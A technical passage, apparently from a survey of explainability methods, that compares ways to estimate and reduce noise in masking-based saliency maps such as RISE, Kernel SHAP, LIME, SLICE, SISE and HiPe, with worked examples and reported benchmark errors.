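Debiased RISE also involves a subtraction, but it changes the quantity being estimated. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* introduced it because the values of RISE maps are hard to interpret on their own. They ran from 0.016 to 0.023 in one image and from 0.375 to 0.550 in another, so no single threshold could separate relevant from irrelevant pixels in both. The debiased value is the RISE value minus the average score with the pixel hidden, which equals the Banzhaf value, at least for $p=0.5$ and masks that switch whole regions on and off. An irrelevant pixel has a target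 value of exactly zero.

To estimate it, the method replaces RISE's weight $m_{n,i}/p$ with $(m_{n,i}-p)/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. A line of algebra shows what this does to a map made from a given set of masks:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{m_{n,i}-p}{p(1-p)}\,v(S_n)=\frac{\hat R_i-\bar v}{1-p}$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average score over the sampled masks. The debiased map is the RISE map shifted by one constant and scaled by another, so the two look identical, noise included, once a viewer rescales the colours to run from the lowest value to the highest. The "bias" is the positive value that RISE gives to irrelevant regions, and removing it does not reduce sampling error. With 4,000 masks, an average score of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, an irrelevant region gets a debiased value of 0 plus or minus 0.014. Subtracting the average score before multiplying by the masks would reduce the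 error to 0.006.

The same work extends the method to colours by filling each hidden cell with one of several colours and making a separate map for each. The *MC-RISE Tutorial*, in the documentation of the open-source saliency package xaitk-saliency, applies this to a stop sign with 1,000 masks, a masking probability of 0.5 and five colours, so each colour covers a given pixel in about 100 masks. With hard-edged masks and the scores assumed above, an irrelevant pixel would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 in each colour map, or 0.02 with centred scores. A reader of the tutorial would have trouble noticing this noise, because the code fixes the seed at 0 and the maps come out the same every time. The package also seems to rescale the maps, since the largest absolute value in each of the five is exactly 1.

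### Pairing each mask with its complement

Another old technique is to query the model with every mask and its complement, the mask that hides what the first one keeps. For RISE at $p=0.5$, each region is then visible in exactly one mask of every pair, so its count is always $N/2$ and the second term of the variance disappears. This also works for blended masks, since a mask and its complement add up to 1 at every pixel. At other keep probabilities, the complement follows a different distribution from the mask, so plain pairing would change the target.

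Covert and Lee proposed pairing for Kernel SHAP in their work on its convergence, and it has since become a common addition. The reason for its success is clearest if we split the score into two parts. Write $S^c$ for the complement of $S$. Then

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}$$

The odd part changes sign when visible and hidden regions swap places, and the even part stays the same. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, build their account of pairing on the fact that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part. The three-region example shows why:

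| Regions kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Odd part | −0.4 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.4 |
| Even part | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

When A appears in the ordering B, A, C, the even part rises from 0.25 to 0.35. In the reverse ordering C, A, B, it falls from 0.35 to 0.25. The two changes cancel, and the same happens for every region and every ordering, because reversing an ordering swaps the regions before a given region with those after it. The even part therefore contributes nothing to the average over all orderings. The odd part alone gives A a change of 0.55 in four of the six orderings and 0.5 in the other two, which averages to the correct 0.533.

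For a regression such as Kernel SHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues prove that pairing splits the fit into two problems, one for the even part and one for the odd part. The even part, which is irrelevant to the answer, then can't distort the coefficients. Without pairing, a sample might contain A but not its complement BC, and A's coefficient would include some of A's even part.

Two-way joint effects cause no sampling error under pairing because the part left over after the best additive fit is even, meaning it has the same value for a mask and its complement. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that paired Kernel SHAP gives exact Shapley values if the score contains no joint effects among three or more regions. The method then needs only $d-1$ suitably different masks and their complements. For 49 cells, this takes 96 queries, plus one each for the empty and full images.

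Three-way effects do leave an error. The three-region example has a bonus of 0.1 when all three regions are visible. If we query A and B with their complements BC and AC, the regression gives 0.55 for A, 0.25 for B and 0 for C, while the exact values are 0.533, 0.233 and 0.033. The largest error is a third of the bonus. The results are usually much worse with four masks that don't form two pairs. For example, querying A, C, AB and AC gives A and B the same value of 0.38.

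Each ordering can also be paired with its reverse. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single such pair also gives exact values when joint effects involve at most two regions. In their test with ten features, paired orderings had clearly smaller errors than paired Kernel SHAP for the same number of samples. But by their count, a pair of orderings took 20 model evaluations, compared with two for a pair of masks. After adjusting for this, they found Kernel SHAP more efficient.

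Orderings still have one advantage after the adjustment. If the score is a sum of separate parts that involve different regions, a single ordering assigns the correct total to each part. In a test with five features, two of which interacted only with each other, one ordering and its reverse gave the exact values for those two, −0.815 and −0.183. Kernel SHAP with 100 sampled pairs gave −0.859 for the first. For the other three features, which had more complicated joint effects, the single pair of orderings was far off, giving 1.48 instead of 0.60 for one of them.

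### When pairing costs more than it saves

Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that pairing never increases the variance of Kernel SHAP in large samples. However, they compare $n$ pairs with $n$ single masks, and the pairs take twice as many queries. The fair comparison can have a different result. Let $V_{\text{odd}}$ and $V_{\text{even}}$ be the variance that comes from the odd and the even part of whatever the additive formula cannot fit. Their formulas imply that with $N$ queries the variances are

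$$\text{single masks: }\frac{V_{\text{odd}}+V_{\text{even}}}{N}\qquad\qquad\text{pairs: }\frac{2V_{\text{odd}}}{N}$$

Pairing removes the even part but leaves half as many independent draws to average out the odd part. It therefore helps only if the even part contributes more noise than the odd part. In the three-region example it contributes about 57 times as much, because the two-way bonus is larger than the three-way one and spreads over the masks in an even pattern. Single masks could work better for a score dominated by three-way effects.

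Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, derive an exact condition for estimators that average weighted scores instead of fitting a regression. Unlike the proof of Mayer and Wüthrich, theirs counts every query. Pairing reduces the total squared error of the Shapley values if and only if

$$G\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(S)\,v(S^c)\big]+\lVert\varphi\rVert^2>0$$

where $G$ is a positive constant that depends on the number of regions and the rule for drawing masks, and $\lVert\varphi\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the Shapley values and an equal split. Probabilities are never negative, so for them the condition holds and pairing beats the plain average. With scores that can be positive or negative, such as a network's raw outputs before their conversion to probabilities, it can fail. Li and colleagues confirmed in experiments that pairing then sometimes increased the error.

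But an estimator that subtracts the average score first is a better alternative to pairing than a plain average. With this estimator, the expectation in the condition becomes the covariance between a mask's score and its complement's score. This covariance may often be negative for image classifiers, because if one mask shows the dog, its complement hides it.

For the difference between two RISE values at $p=0.5$, a similar calculation gives a simple comparison. Let the scores have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two scores in a pair. If the two regions have equal targets and the scores vary by about the same amount whichever region is visible, the variances are

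$$\text{plain: }\frac{2(\mu^2+\sigma^2)}{N}\qquad\text{centred: }\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\qquad\text{paired: }\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{N}$$

A purely additive score has $\rho=-1$, because any increase in a mask's score lowers its complement's score by the same amount. In that case, pairing leaves twice the variance that centring would. Combining the two does not help, because pairing already fixes every region's count, so subtracting a constant from the scores only shifts the whole map.

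The three results do not conflict, because pairing helps when the part of the score it removes is larger than the part that remains. Kernel SHAP already removes the additive effects, which are odd, and two-way joint effects usually make up much of the rest. RISE and other weighted averages leave the additive effects in, so they generally do better with centring. Fumagalli and colleagues agree that pairing is not guaranteed to help, since it halves the number of independent observations. In their tests with 10,000 queries, however, it beat unpaired sampling on every dataset they show.

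The three-region example allows an exact comparison. The table gives the expected squared error of the Shapley values, summed over A, B and C, after four queries of partly hidden images. The scores of the empty and full images are known in every case.

| Estimator | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Weighted average of the scores | 0.176 |
| The same, with two complementary pairs | 0.104 |
| The same, without pairs but minus the average score | 0.055 |
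| The same, minus the average score of masks of equal size | 0.035 |
| Regression on four different masks, not two pairs | 0.018 |
| Regression on two different complementary pairs | 0.0017 |

Some of the gap arises because masks can repeat in the weighted averages but not in the regressions. The subtracted averages are also exact. In practice they have to be estimated from the same sample, but Li and colleagues show that the resulting extra error shrinks as $1/N^2$ and soon becomes negligible.

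A RISE user could also take advantage of the last two rows. A regression that weights all masks equally estimates the Banzhaf values, which have the same pattern as the RISE values at $p=0.5$. With a fixed grid of 49 cells and hard masks, the regression could use the same 4,000 queries. RISE's shifted and blended masks are a problem because they assign a value to each of 50,176 pixels, far more than 4,000 scores can determine without further assumptions.

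### How many regions each mask should keep

Shapley estimators also have to decide how often to draw masks of each size, that is, how many regions should be visible. This choice need not affect the target, because the estimator can give less weight to the sizes it draws more often. It does affect the noise. For a 7 by 7 grid, four rules give these proportions:

| Rule for drawing masks | Keep only 1 cell or all but 1 | Keep 20 to 29 cells |
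|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 23% | 9% |
| Leverage SHAP | 4% | 21% |
| Li and colleagues | 11% | 15% |
| RISE with $p=0.5$ | almost never | 85% |

Kernel SHAP draws masks in proportion to their weight in the regression. Leverage SHAP, which Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter published in 2025, draws them in proportion to their leverage, which measures how strongly a mask's score affects the fitted coefficients. A mask that keeps one cell has far higher leverage than one that keeps 24, but so many more masks keep 24 that the total leverage is the same for every mask size (the number of cells kept). Leverage SHAP therefore draws every size equally often.

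Li and colleagues' rule lies between those of Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP. It draws size $s$ with a probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$, and they prove that this is the only choice that minimises their bound on the number of queries for weighted averages. Under Kernel SHAP's rule, half-full masks are rare, so the estimator gives each one a large weight, and a single one can change the map a great deal. Leverage SHAP's rule has the same problem with nearly empty and nearly full masks. Under Li and colleagues' rule, masks with the same score change the map by the same total amount, whatever their size. Their query bounds for the other two rules are larger by a factor that grows with $\log d$. These bounds are worst-case guarantees that assume scores stay within fixed limits, and Li and colleagues mention a constructed example with increasingly large scores in which Leverage SHAP's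 rule does better.

Unlike the other three rules, RISE's own size distribution is part of the definition of a RISE value. Using any of those rules without reweighting would therefore produce a map of a different quantity, whether steadier or noisier.

Stratification goes further by removing the noise caused by differences in average score between mask sizes. It either fixes the number of masks of each size in advance, or averages the scores within each size and combines the averages in the known proportions. In the three-region example, the average score is 0.17 for masks with one visible region and 0.4 for masks with two, and accounting for this difference reduces the error from 0.055 to 0.035. Results from Li and colleagues also suggest that accounting for mask size can help. Their method, Adalina, estimates the average score during sampling and subtracts it. It did well on most of the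 quantities they tested, but for the Shapley value, a version of Kernel SHAP that subtracts an amount proportional to the number of visible regions was sometimes clearly better. Subtracting such an amount suits scores that rise as more of the input appears.

Orderings can be chosen in a similar way. Two random orderings may be nearly alike, in which case the second adds little information. Rory Mitchell and colleagues (2022) developed ways to select sets of orderings that are spread out, and so represent all possible orderings better than a random set of the same size. The simplest such set is an ordering and its reverse. Quasi-random masks, discussed later with sensitivity measures, are spread out for the same reason.

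LIME wastes queries in a different way, by drawing masks without regard to its kernel and weighting them afterward. Suppose the weight falls by a factor of $e\approx2.72$ with each hidden cell. A typical mask hides about half of the 49 cells, so its weight is about $2\times10^{-11}$. Among 4,000 such masks, the few with the most visible cells have nearly all the weight, and the other queries contribute almost nothing. The weights are expected to sum to only about $3\times10^{-5}$, so a penalty of ordinary strength, such as 1, outweighs the data and pushes every coefficient close to zero.

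Zeren Tan, Yang Tian and Jian Li (2023) identified these small weights as a cause of LIME's instability. Their method, GLIME, builds the weights into the sampling, so in this example it would keep each cell with a probability of 0.73 and count all masks equally. Every query now contributes, and the exact regression has the same solution as before if it has no penalty. With a penalty, the solution changes because the data count for much more relative to the penalty. The amount of instability these weights cause depends on LIME's kernel, and it is small for a wide kernel that treats most masks alike.

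### Fitting a cheap model and sampling only its error

Centring, stratification and regression all subtract a prediction from the score before the random weights multiply it. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that a wide range of estimators have the same leading error for a region:

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\gamma(S)\,\{v(S)-h(S)\}\big]$$

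Here $\gamma(S)$ is a mask's weight for that region, which depends on the target and on how often the procedure draws the mask. The function $h$ is a surrogate, a simpler stand-in for the model. A plain weighted average has $h=0$. Stratification implicitly uses group averages, and Kernel SHAP uses the additive formula that fits the scores best. The better the surrogate predicts the scores, the less noise remains. The surrogate doesn't have to be correct, because sampling corrects its errors.

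The formula ignores smaller errors, such as those from fitting the surrogate itself. Liu and colleagues prove that these become negligible once the number of queries is somewhat larger than the number of regions, $d$. The number of queries has to grow like $d\log^2 d$ for Leverage SHAP and like $d\log^4 d$ for Kernel SHAP. The bounds contain unspecified constants, so a user can't tell from them whether 4,000 queries are enough for 49 cells.

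Seen this way, an obvious improvement is to use a more flexible surrogate than an additive formula. The regression-adjusted estimator of Witter and colleagues does so in four steps:

1. Query the model on a random sample of masks.
2. Fit a set of decision trees that predicts the score from the mask.
3. Compute the exact Shapley values of the trees, for which fast algorithms exist.
4. Estimate the Shapley values of the remaining error, $v-h$, from the sampled masks and add them.

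Stopping after the third step would leave a bias because the trees never match the model perfectly, and more queries might not bring the estimate to the target. The fourth step removes this bias but adds some variance.

OddSHAP, Fumagalli and colleagues' method, uses the trees only to decide which joint effects matter. It pairs all masks, fits the trees, and picks the strongest joint effects among odd numbers of regions, since effects among even numbers cancel. It then runs a regression with those effects and the individual regions as variables. By default it allows one variable for every ten queries. With 4,000 queries and 49 cells, that allows 400 variables, which are the 49 cells and 351 joint effects. There are 18,424 possible three-way effects alone. If the budget is too small even for the individual regions, OddSHAP uses the Shapley values of the trees instead.

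Liu and colleagues' own method, EASE, also adapts the sampling. It uses some of its queries on a pilot sample, chooses from the results how often to draw masks of each size, and then collects new masks at those frequencies. It chooses both the frequencies and the surrogate to minimise the leading error directly. Liu and colleagues report that EASE has lower error than existing estimators across several kinds of target for the same number of queries.

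Fumagalli and colleagues compared many of these estimators, using about 100 queries per region, on eight models for which they could compute exact Shapley values. The table shows the mean squared error in units of 0.00001 for five of the models.

| Model (regions, queries) | Unbiased Kernel SHAP | Random orderings | Leverage SHAP | Regression-adjusted | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (16; 1,705) | 12 | 12 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
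| DistilBERT, text (14; 1,440) | 75 | 62 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Cancer, trees (30; 2,281) | 2,200 | 11 | 3.2 | 30 | 0.42 |
| CG60, trees (60; 5,521) | 210 | 14 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 0.62 |
| NHANES, trees (79; 5,864) | 4,700 | 350 | 62 | 24 | 5.8 |

The unbiased version of Kernel SHAP is a weighted average that subtracts nothing from the scores, so its column shows how much multiplying masks by whole scores hurts the estimates. OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight models. Regression adjustment was less dependable. It did worse than Leverage SHAP, which uses no trees, on two of the tree models in the table.

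The relevant test for images is the vision transformer, which classified photographs divided into a 4 by 4 grid. Regression adjustment reduced the typical error per region from 0.011 with random orderings to 0.003, which cut the squared error to a twelfth. If the error variance is proportional to $1/N$, random orderings would need about 20,000 queries to match what regression adjustment achieved with 1,705. This is a large reduction, but on the cancer data the highest and lowest errors in the table differ by a factor of about 5,000.

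Most of the evidence for very large gains comes from decision trees, which a surrogate made of decision trees can imitate particularly well. Li and colleagues tested up to 3,072 features, including the pixels of small images, but every model was a set of trees. Fumagalli and colleagues' comparison included two neural networks, but their inputs were divided into only 16 and 14 regions, and the queries covered 2.6% and 8.8% of all possible masks. The size of the gain remains uncertain for a neural network and a grid of 49 cells, where exact values cannot feasibly be computed.

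One result suggests that neural networks really are harder. The comparison included a fixed set of masks, designed by Zhou and colleagues in 2025, that gives exact answers if no joint effect involves five or more regions. It had the lowest error of any method on the cancer data, 0.064 in the table's units. But its error was 53 on the vision transformer, more than four times that of random orderings, and 160 on DistilBERT. Fumagalli and colleagues checked the joint effects directly and found that those among five or more regions were mostly negligible in the tree models but substantial in the two networks. A surrogate limited to a few hundred simple effects cannot capture all of these, so random sampling must estimate a larger share of a network's score.

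## Using masks that follow the image or the model

A fixed grid is laid out without regard to what the photograph shows, so its borders run through heads and wheels, and many of its masks differ only in how much sky they show. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) argues that RISE needs so many queries because it wastes some on hiding regions that have little effect on the score and others on random masks that nearly repeat earlier ones. If so, better masks would give a usable map with far fewer queries.

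Unlike a better estimator, new regions or a new rule for choosing masks usually change the quantity being estimated, so the resulting map may be steadier but measure something different from the original.

### Fewer and larger regions

The simplest way to reduce noise in a map is to use a coarser grid. Suppose again that a photograph scores 0.8, and that about half the cells contribute equally to the score while the others contribute nothing. The table shows how many hard-edged masks are needed at $p=0.5$ for the difference between a useful and a useless cell to reach five times its standard deviation.

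| Grid | Difference in RISE value | Masks, original RISE | Masks, centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 0.05 | 3,600 | 400 |
| 7 by 7 | 0.016 | 32,500 | 1,250 |
| 14 by 14 | 0.004 | 485,000 | 4,900 |

The last column is a best case because it assumes a purely additive score. If joint effects keep the spread of the scores the same on every grid, the number of masks grows with the square of the number of cells, with or without centring. Halving the width of the cells then needs sixteen times as many masks.

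Sakowicz (2022) found the same trade-off in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, a master's thesis on RISE. About 300 masks were usually enough for a stable map on a coarse grid, while grids finer than 12 by 12 gave noisy maps unless he used more than 10,000 masks. Coarse grids lose detail, however. He tested RISE on 200 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with 4,000 masks and $p=0.5$. The highest point of the map fell on the object 71% of the time with a grid of 16 cells and 86% with a grid of 81 cells.

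Smaller cells also make a random mask less likely to show a whole object. If an object covers four cells of a 7 by 7 grid, a mask shows all of it with probability 1/16, or about 250 times in 4,000 masks. On a 14 by 14 grid, the same object covers 16 cells, and the probability falls to 1/65,536. If the model needs to see the whole object, almost no mask will get a high score, and the map will be mostly noise.

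### Irregular cells and two artefacts

Sakowicz's own method, VRISE (Voronoi-RISE), changes the shape of the cells:

1. Scatter random points over the image and assign every pixel to the nearest point. The resulting polygons form a Voronoi mesh.
2. Repeat this to get many different meshes. Most of his tests used 1,000.
3. For each mask, take one of the meshes, keep a random selection of its cells and blur the borders.
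4. Query the model and add the mask to the running total, weighted by its score and adjusted for the share of the image it leaves visible.

The cells don't depend on the image or the model. Sakowicz expected large irregular cells, redrawn many times, to trace objects more precisely than large squares.

He also replaced masks that hide or show the entire image, since these shift the whole map evenly and give no information about location. With 16 cells and a keep probability of 0.125, about 12% of masks hide everything. With 49 cells and a keep probability of 0.5, the chance that a mask hides or shows everything is about 4 in a million billion, so the change makes no difference to an ordinary RISE map.

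To measure stability, Sakowicz compared maps from separate runs using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. These are the averages for ResNet50 on the 142 photographs that contain a single object, over eight combinations of cell number and keep probability:

| Masks | RISE | VRISE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9572 | 0.9519 |
| 250 | 0.9820 | 0.9791 |
| 500 | 0.9911 | 0.9896 |
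| 1,000 | 0.9957 | 0.9946 |
| 4,000 | 0.9988 | 0.9985 |

RISE's SSIM falls short of 1 by 0.043 with 100 masks and by 0.0043 with 1,000, which matches the $1/N$ rate. VRISE's shortfall is 12% to 26% larger throughout, so it would need about that many more masks to be equally stable. These values look much higher than the correlations that Koprolin and colleagues found between weather maps, but SSIM is also higher when two maps have the same overall brightness and contrast.

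The number of meshes had a larger effect on stability. With a single mesh per map, two runs could differ greatly, because each run had its own set of borders. VRISE needed at least 100 meshes to compete with RISE, and Sakowicz recommends 500. VRISE beat RISE only with large cells. At $p=0.5$, the highest point of its map fell on the object more often than RISE's with 16 cells (76% against 71%), but less often with 81 smaller cells (84% against 86%). Blur mattered more than the shape of the cells, and strong blur made the maps steadier but less accurate.

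Sakowicz describes two artefacts that affect both methods. The first, feature slicing, occurs when a cell border cuts through something the model recognises. He hand-drew a mesh that gave each goldfish in a photograph its own cell, with a keep probability of 0.125. When he added a border that cut the most important fish in two, another fish scored highest in the map. When he cut that fish as well, a piece of the first fish scored highest.

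If the fish is in its own cell, every mask that keeps the cell shows the whole fish. If the fish is split between two cells that the masks keep independently, only one in eight of the masks that keep one half also shows the other. More masks from the same mesh would not help, because the split changes the quantity being estimated. Using many meshes, or RISE's random shifts, moves the cell borders so that they don't always split the fish.

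In the second artefact, saliency misattribution, an irrelevant region gets credit because it was visible together with a relevant one. Sakowicz writes that this decreases as the number of masks grows, which is true only of the credit due to chance, such as the coincidence that made C tie with A in the four-mask example. The rest remains because RISE's target itself gives an irrelevant region the average score. If the score is 1 when the cell containing a dog is visible and 0 otherwise, that average equals the keep probability, while the dog's cell always has a value of 1.

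His own demonstration has a dog in one cell, a cat in another and nothing relevant in a third. When he raised the keep probability to 0.9, the irrelevant cell looked almost as important as the dog's. Debiased RISE would remove this part of the credit at any keep probability.

### Superpixels and SLICE

Superpixels group neighbouring pixels in the image by colour, assuming that those of similar colour usually belong to the same thing. A mask can then hide a whole ear without cutting into the eye. A few dozen superpixels can follow outlines that would take hundreds of square grid cells to match.

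*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, the LIME coefficient of a superpixel resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. An integrated gradient adds up a pixel's gradient along a path from the baseline to the image. Because the coefficient behaves like a sum, a large superpixel can outrank a small one whose individual pixels matter more, and positive and negative contributions within a superpixel can cancel out.

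A map can be unstable even when its regions fit the image well. *GLIME* (2023) includes two LIME maps that differ noticeably between seeds even with 16,384 masks, and attributes this instability partly to the tiny kernel weights described in the previous section. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) reports that LIME sometimes finds no relevant region and gives all superpixels small, almost equal coefficients. This could happen when the model needs to see most of an object, because a typical LIME mask hides about half of it.

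SLICE (stabilized LIME for consistent explanations) tries to solve the problem by removing unreliable superpixels. Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), in *SLICE*, observed that the same superpixel could count in favour of a class in one LIME run and against it in the next. Their method has four steps:

1. Blur the hidden superpixels instead of blackening them, and choose the strength of blur at which an additive formula fits the scores best.
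2. Query the model on random masks, then resample the results with replacement 10,000 times (a bootstrap) and fit a regression to each resample.
3. Drop every superpixel whose coefficient is positive in some of the fits and negative in others.
4. Repeat with the remaining superpixels, for up to ten rounds.

The bootstrap reuses existing scores, so it needs no extra queries. But the third step is strict, because 10,000 normally distributed estimates will all have the same sign only if their mean is nearly four standard errors from zero. A superpixel with a real but modest effect can therefore disappear from the map if there are too few queries. With four times as many queries, effects half as large would pass.

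Bora and colleagues ran SLICE and LIME 20 times on each of 100 photographs with two classifiers, and SLICE was significantly more consistent. Their consistency score combines how often superpixels change sign with how well their rankings agree between runs. The score somewhat favours SLICE, because SLICE removes the superpixels most likely to change sign. The ranking part is also narrow, because at least 80% of its weight is on whether two runs put the same superpixel first.

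In separate tests of SLICE's two parts, blur alone improved consistency more than dropping superpixels alone. In an example with 500 masks per run, the scores varied much less with weak blur than with black fills. But a blurred superpixel still shows the model much of its content, so the improvement from blur comes with a change in what the scores measure.

In *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025) confirmed on three datasets that SLICE is more consistent than LIME, but they dispute the claim that it describes the model better. They also built GRID-LIME, which uses a regular grid instead of superpixels, and found it more stable than LIME, so regions evidently don't have to follow the image for a map to be stable.

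### Masks from the network's own feature maps

Convolutional networks such as VGG16 and ResNet50 contain thousands of feature maps, each a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned detector responds at each position in the image. Score-CAM, which Haofan Wang and colleagues published in 2020, turns the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into masks. It enlarges each one to the size of the image, scales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it. The model's score for the masked image becomes that feature map's weight in the saliency map. This takes one query per feature map, or 512 for VGG16 and 2,048 for ResNet50.

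The last layer has a low resolution, so the maps are blurry. SISE (semantic input sampling for explanation), the method of Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, adds detail from earlier layers:

1. Collect the feature maps from the end of each block of layers. ResNet50 has five blocks with 3,904 feature maps in total.
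2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, and discard the feature maps whose average gradient is zero or negative. About 1,900 remain.
3. Use these as masks and make a saliency map for each block. Divide each mask by its total visible area, so that large masks don't give too much credit to the background.
4. Merge the five saliency maps from the earliest block to the last, each time removing areas that the later one does not highlight.

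On the same graphics processor, SISE took 9.2 seconds per image and RISE with about 8,000 masks took 26.1. Sattarzadeh and colleagues then kept only feature maps with a gradient above 30% of the largest gradient, which reduced the time to 2.2 seconds and barely changed the result. A threshold of 50% reduced the time to 0.65 seconds with a slight loss of quality. Neither SISE nor Score-CAM draws masks at random, so a second run gives the same map.

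However, both methods require access to the network's internal layers. SISE also needs gradients and works only on convolutional networks. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, value masking methods partly because these methods work on commercial systems whose workings are hidden. Methods that make masks from feature maps cannot be used on such systems.

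Random masks are easier to transfer to other kinds of model. D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors, samples masks as RISE does. Sakowicz explains that it changes only the weights, because a detector can return several predictions with different confidences.

### When the masks supply the shapes

The main objection to these designs is that masks shaped like objects can produce a map shaped like objects whatever the model does. If a model gave every masked image the same score, RISE's random masks would average out to a nearly flat map, but Score-CAM would add up the feature maps with equal weights, producing a picture of where the network's detectors respond. If 70% of the masks left a dog visible and 30% left the lawn visible, the dog would appear more than twice as bright, although hiding it made no difference to the score.

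Sattarzadeh and colleagues' results do not rule out this concern, because SISE's advantage over RISE was much larger when measured against human annotations than when measured by the model's own score. With ResNet50, 66% of the total value in SISE's maps lay on the annotated objects, compared with 33% for RISE. Some of this difference arises because RISE gives irrelevant regions a positive value. The researchers also kept only the top 15% of pixels in each map and measured how far the model's score fell. The average drop with ResNet50 was 31% for SISE and 40% for RISE. With VGG16, it was 38% for SISE and 40% for RISE.

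The model's scores still determine how much each mask counts. If a mask shows only the lawn and the model no longer detects a dog, that mask gets little weight in the map for "dog". SISE also discards feature maps that count against the class. In photographs with several kinds of object, it produces clearly different maps for different classes.

This reply is stronger for superpixels. If the model's score never changes, LIME's regression gives every superpixel a coefficient of zero, so the values on the map come from the model and only the outlines of the patches come from the image. But noise in those values appears as patches shaped like ears and paws, which are harder to recognise as noise than the round blobs on a RISE map.

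Centring could give weighted averages the same protection. If Score-CAM or SISE subtracted the average score before weighting the masks, a model with constant scores would produce a blank map, without extra queries. The map can also be checked without extra queries by shuffling the scores among the masks and rebuilding it, because any shapes that remain come from the masks.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more drastic check, which replaces the network's weights with random values and tests whether the map changes. Sakowicz argues that black-box methods pass by design, because their maps depend on the model only through its scores. Methods that use feature-map masks could still fail, because even random filters can respond to edges and pass those outlines on to the map.

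### Starting coarse and refining

Adaptive methods get their information about the model only from its scores. They begin with a rough search, then focus later queries on regions where the early ones found an effect. IASSA (iterative and adaptive sampling with spatial attention), which Bhavan Vasu and Chengjiang Long presented in 2020, uses the map from one round to guide the sampling in the next. However, if noise gives a useful region a low value in the first round, later rounds may test it too rarely to correct the error.

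Hierarchical perturbation (HiPe), the method of Cooper and colleagues, uses no random masks. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, their rules give the following procedure:

1. Divide the image into 8 by 8 cells. Move a window of 2 by 2 cells across it one cell at a time, which gives 49 positions.
2. At each position, fill the window with its average colour and query the model. If the score falls, add the drop to the map at that position. Ignore any rise.
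3. Set a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values in the map, and keep only areas that reach it.
4. Halve the width of the cells and repeat within those areas. The windows are 56 pixels wide in the first round, 28 in the second and 14 in the third.

The three rounds would take only 1,235 masked queries even if no area were discarded. Cooper and colleagues report that HiPe is over 20 times faster than existing black-box methods and produces maps of similar or better quality. Two runs on the same model and image give the same map.

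However, HiPe hides only one window at a time, so like occlusion it can miss both dogs in the two-dog photograph. If hiding a dog's lead lowers the score slightly, the lead sets the threshold and HiPe uses all its remaining queries there. Cooper and colleagues illustrate HiPe's advantage over RISE on an artificial image with one blurred spot, using the sum of the pixel values as the model. A sum has no joint effects, so this test could not reveal HiPe's weakness with them.

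The final values in a HiPe map are also hard to interpret. Areas that pass the threshold can gain value in every round, while the others keep the values they already had. Part of the map's contrast therefore reflects how many times the method tested each area.

Using fewer model runs matters most for very large images. Innani and colleagues note that in pathology, where one scanned slide can contain billions of pixels, a RISE-style map takes thousands of model runs per slide. They also warn that blank or single-colour patches don't look like real tissue and distort the map. HiPe's average colour may blend in better than black, but a uniform pink patch still doesn't look like tissue.

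## Measuring sensitivity or dependence instead of the average score

RISE reduces thousands of scores to one average per region. If adding a region raises the score under half of the masks and lowers it by the same amount under the other half, the changes cancel out and the region looks irrelevant, however many masks the method tries. Two methods therefore replace the average with another statistic. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) measures how much of the variation in the score each region accounts for. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) measures how strongly the score depends on whether a region is visible. Both papers report that their maps stabilize after fewer queries than RISE maps.

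### Splitting the variance of the score

Physicists and economists use Sobol indices to find out which inputs of a numerical model cause most of the variation in its output. For an image, the inputs are the regions of a random mask. If the mask sets each region independently, the score splits uniquely into a constant, a part for each region alone, a part for each pair of regions, and so on. These parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the score:

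$$\mathrm{Var}(v)=\sum_i V_i+\sum_{i<j}V_{ij}+\dots+V_{1,\dots,d}$$

The first-order index of region $i$ is $V_i$ divided by the total variance. The total index is the sum of all terms that involve region $i$, including its joint effects with other regions, divided by the same variance.

In the three-region example, the scores of the eight masks have a variance of 0.086. A alone accounts for 80% of it, B alone for 15%, and the joint effect of A and B for 4.5%. The other four terms account for about 0.2% each.

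| Region | Banzhaf value | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.525 | 0.800 | 0.849 |
| B | 0.225 | 0.147 | 0.196 |
| C | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

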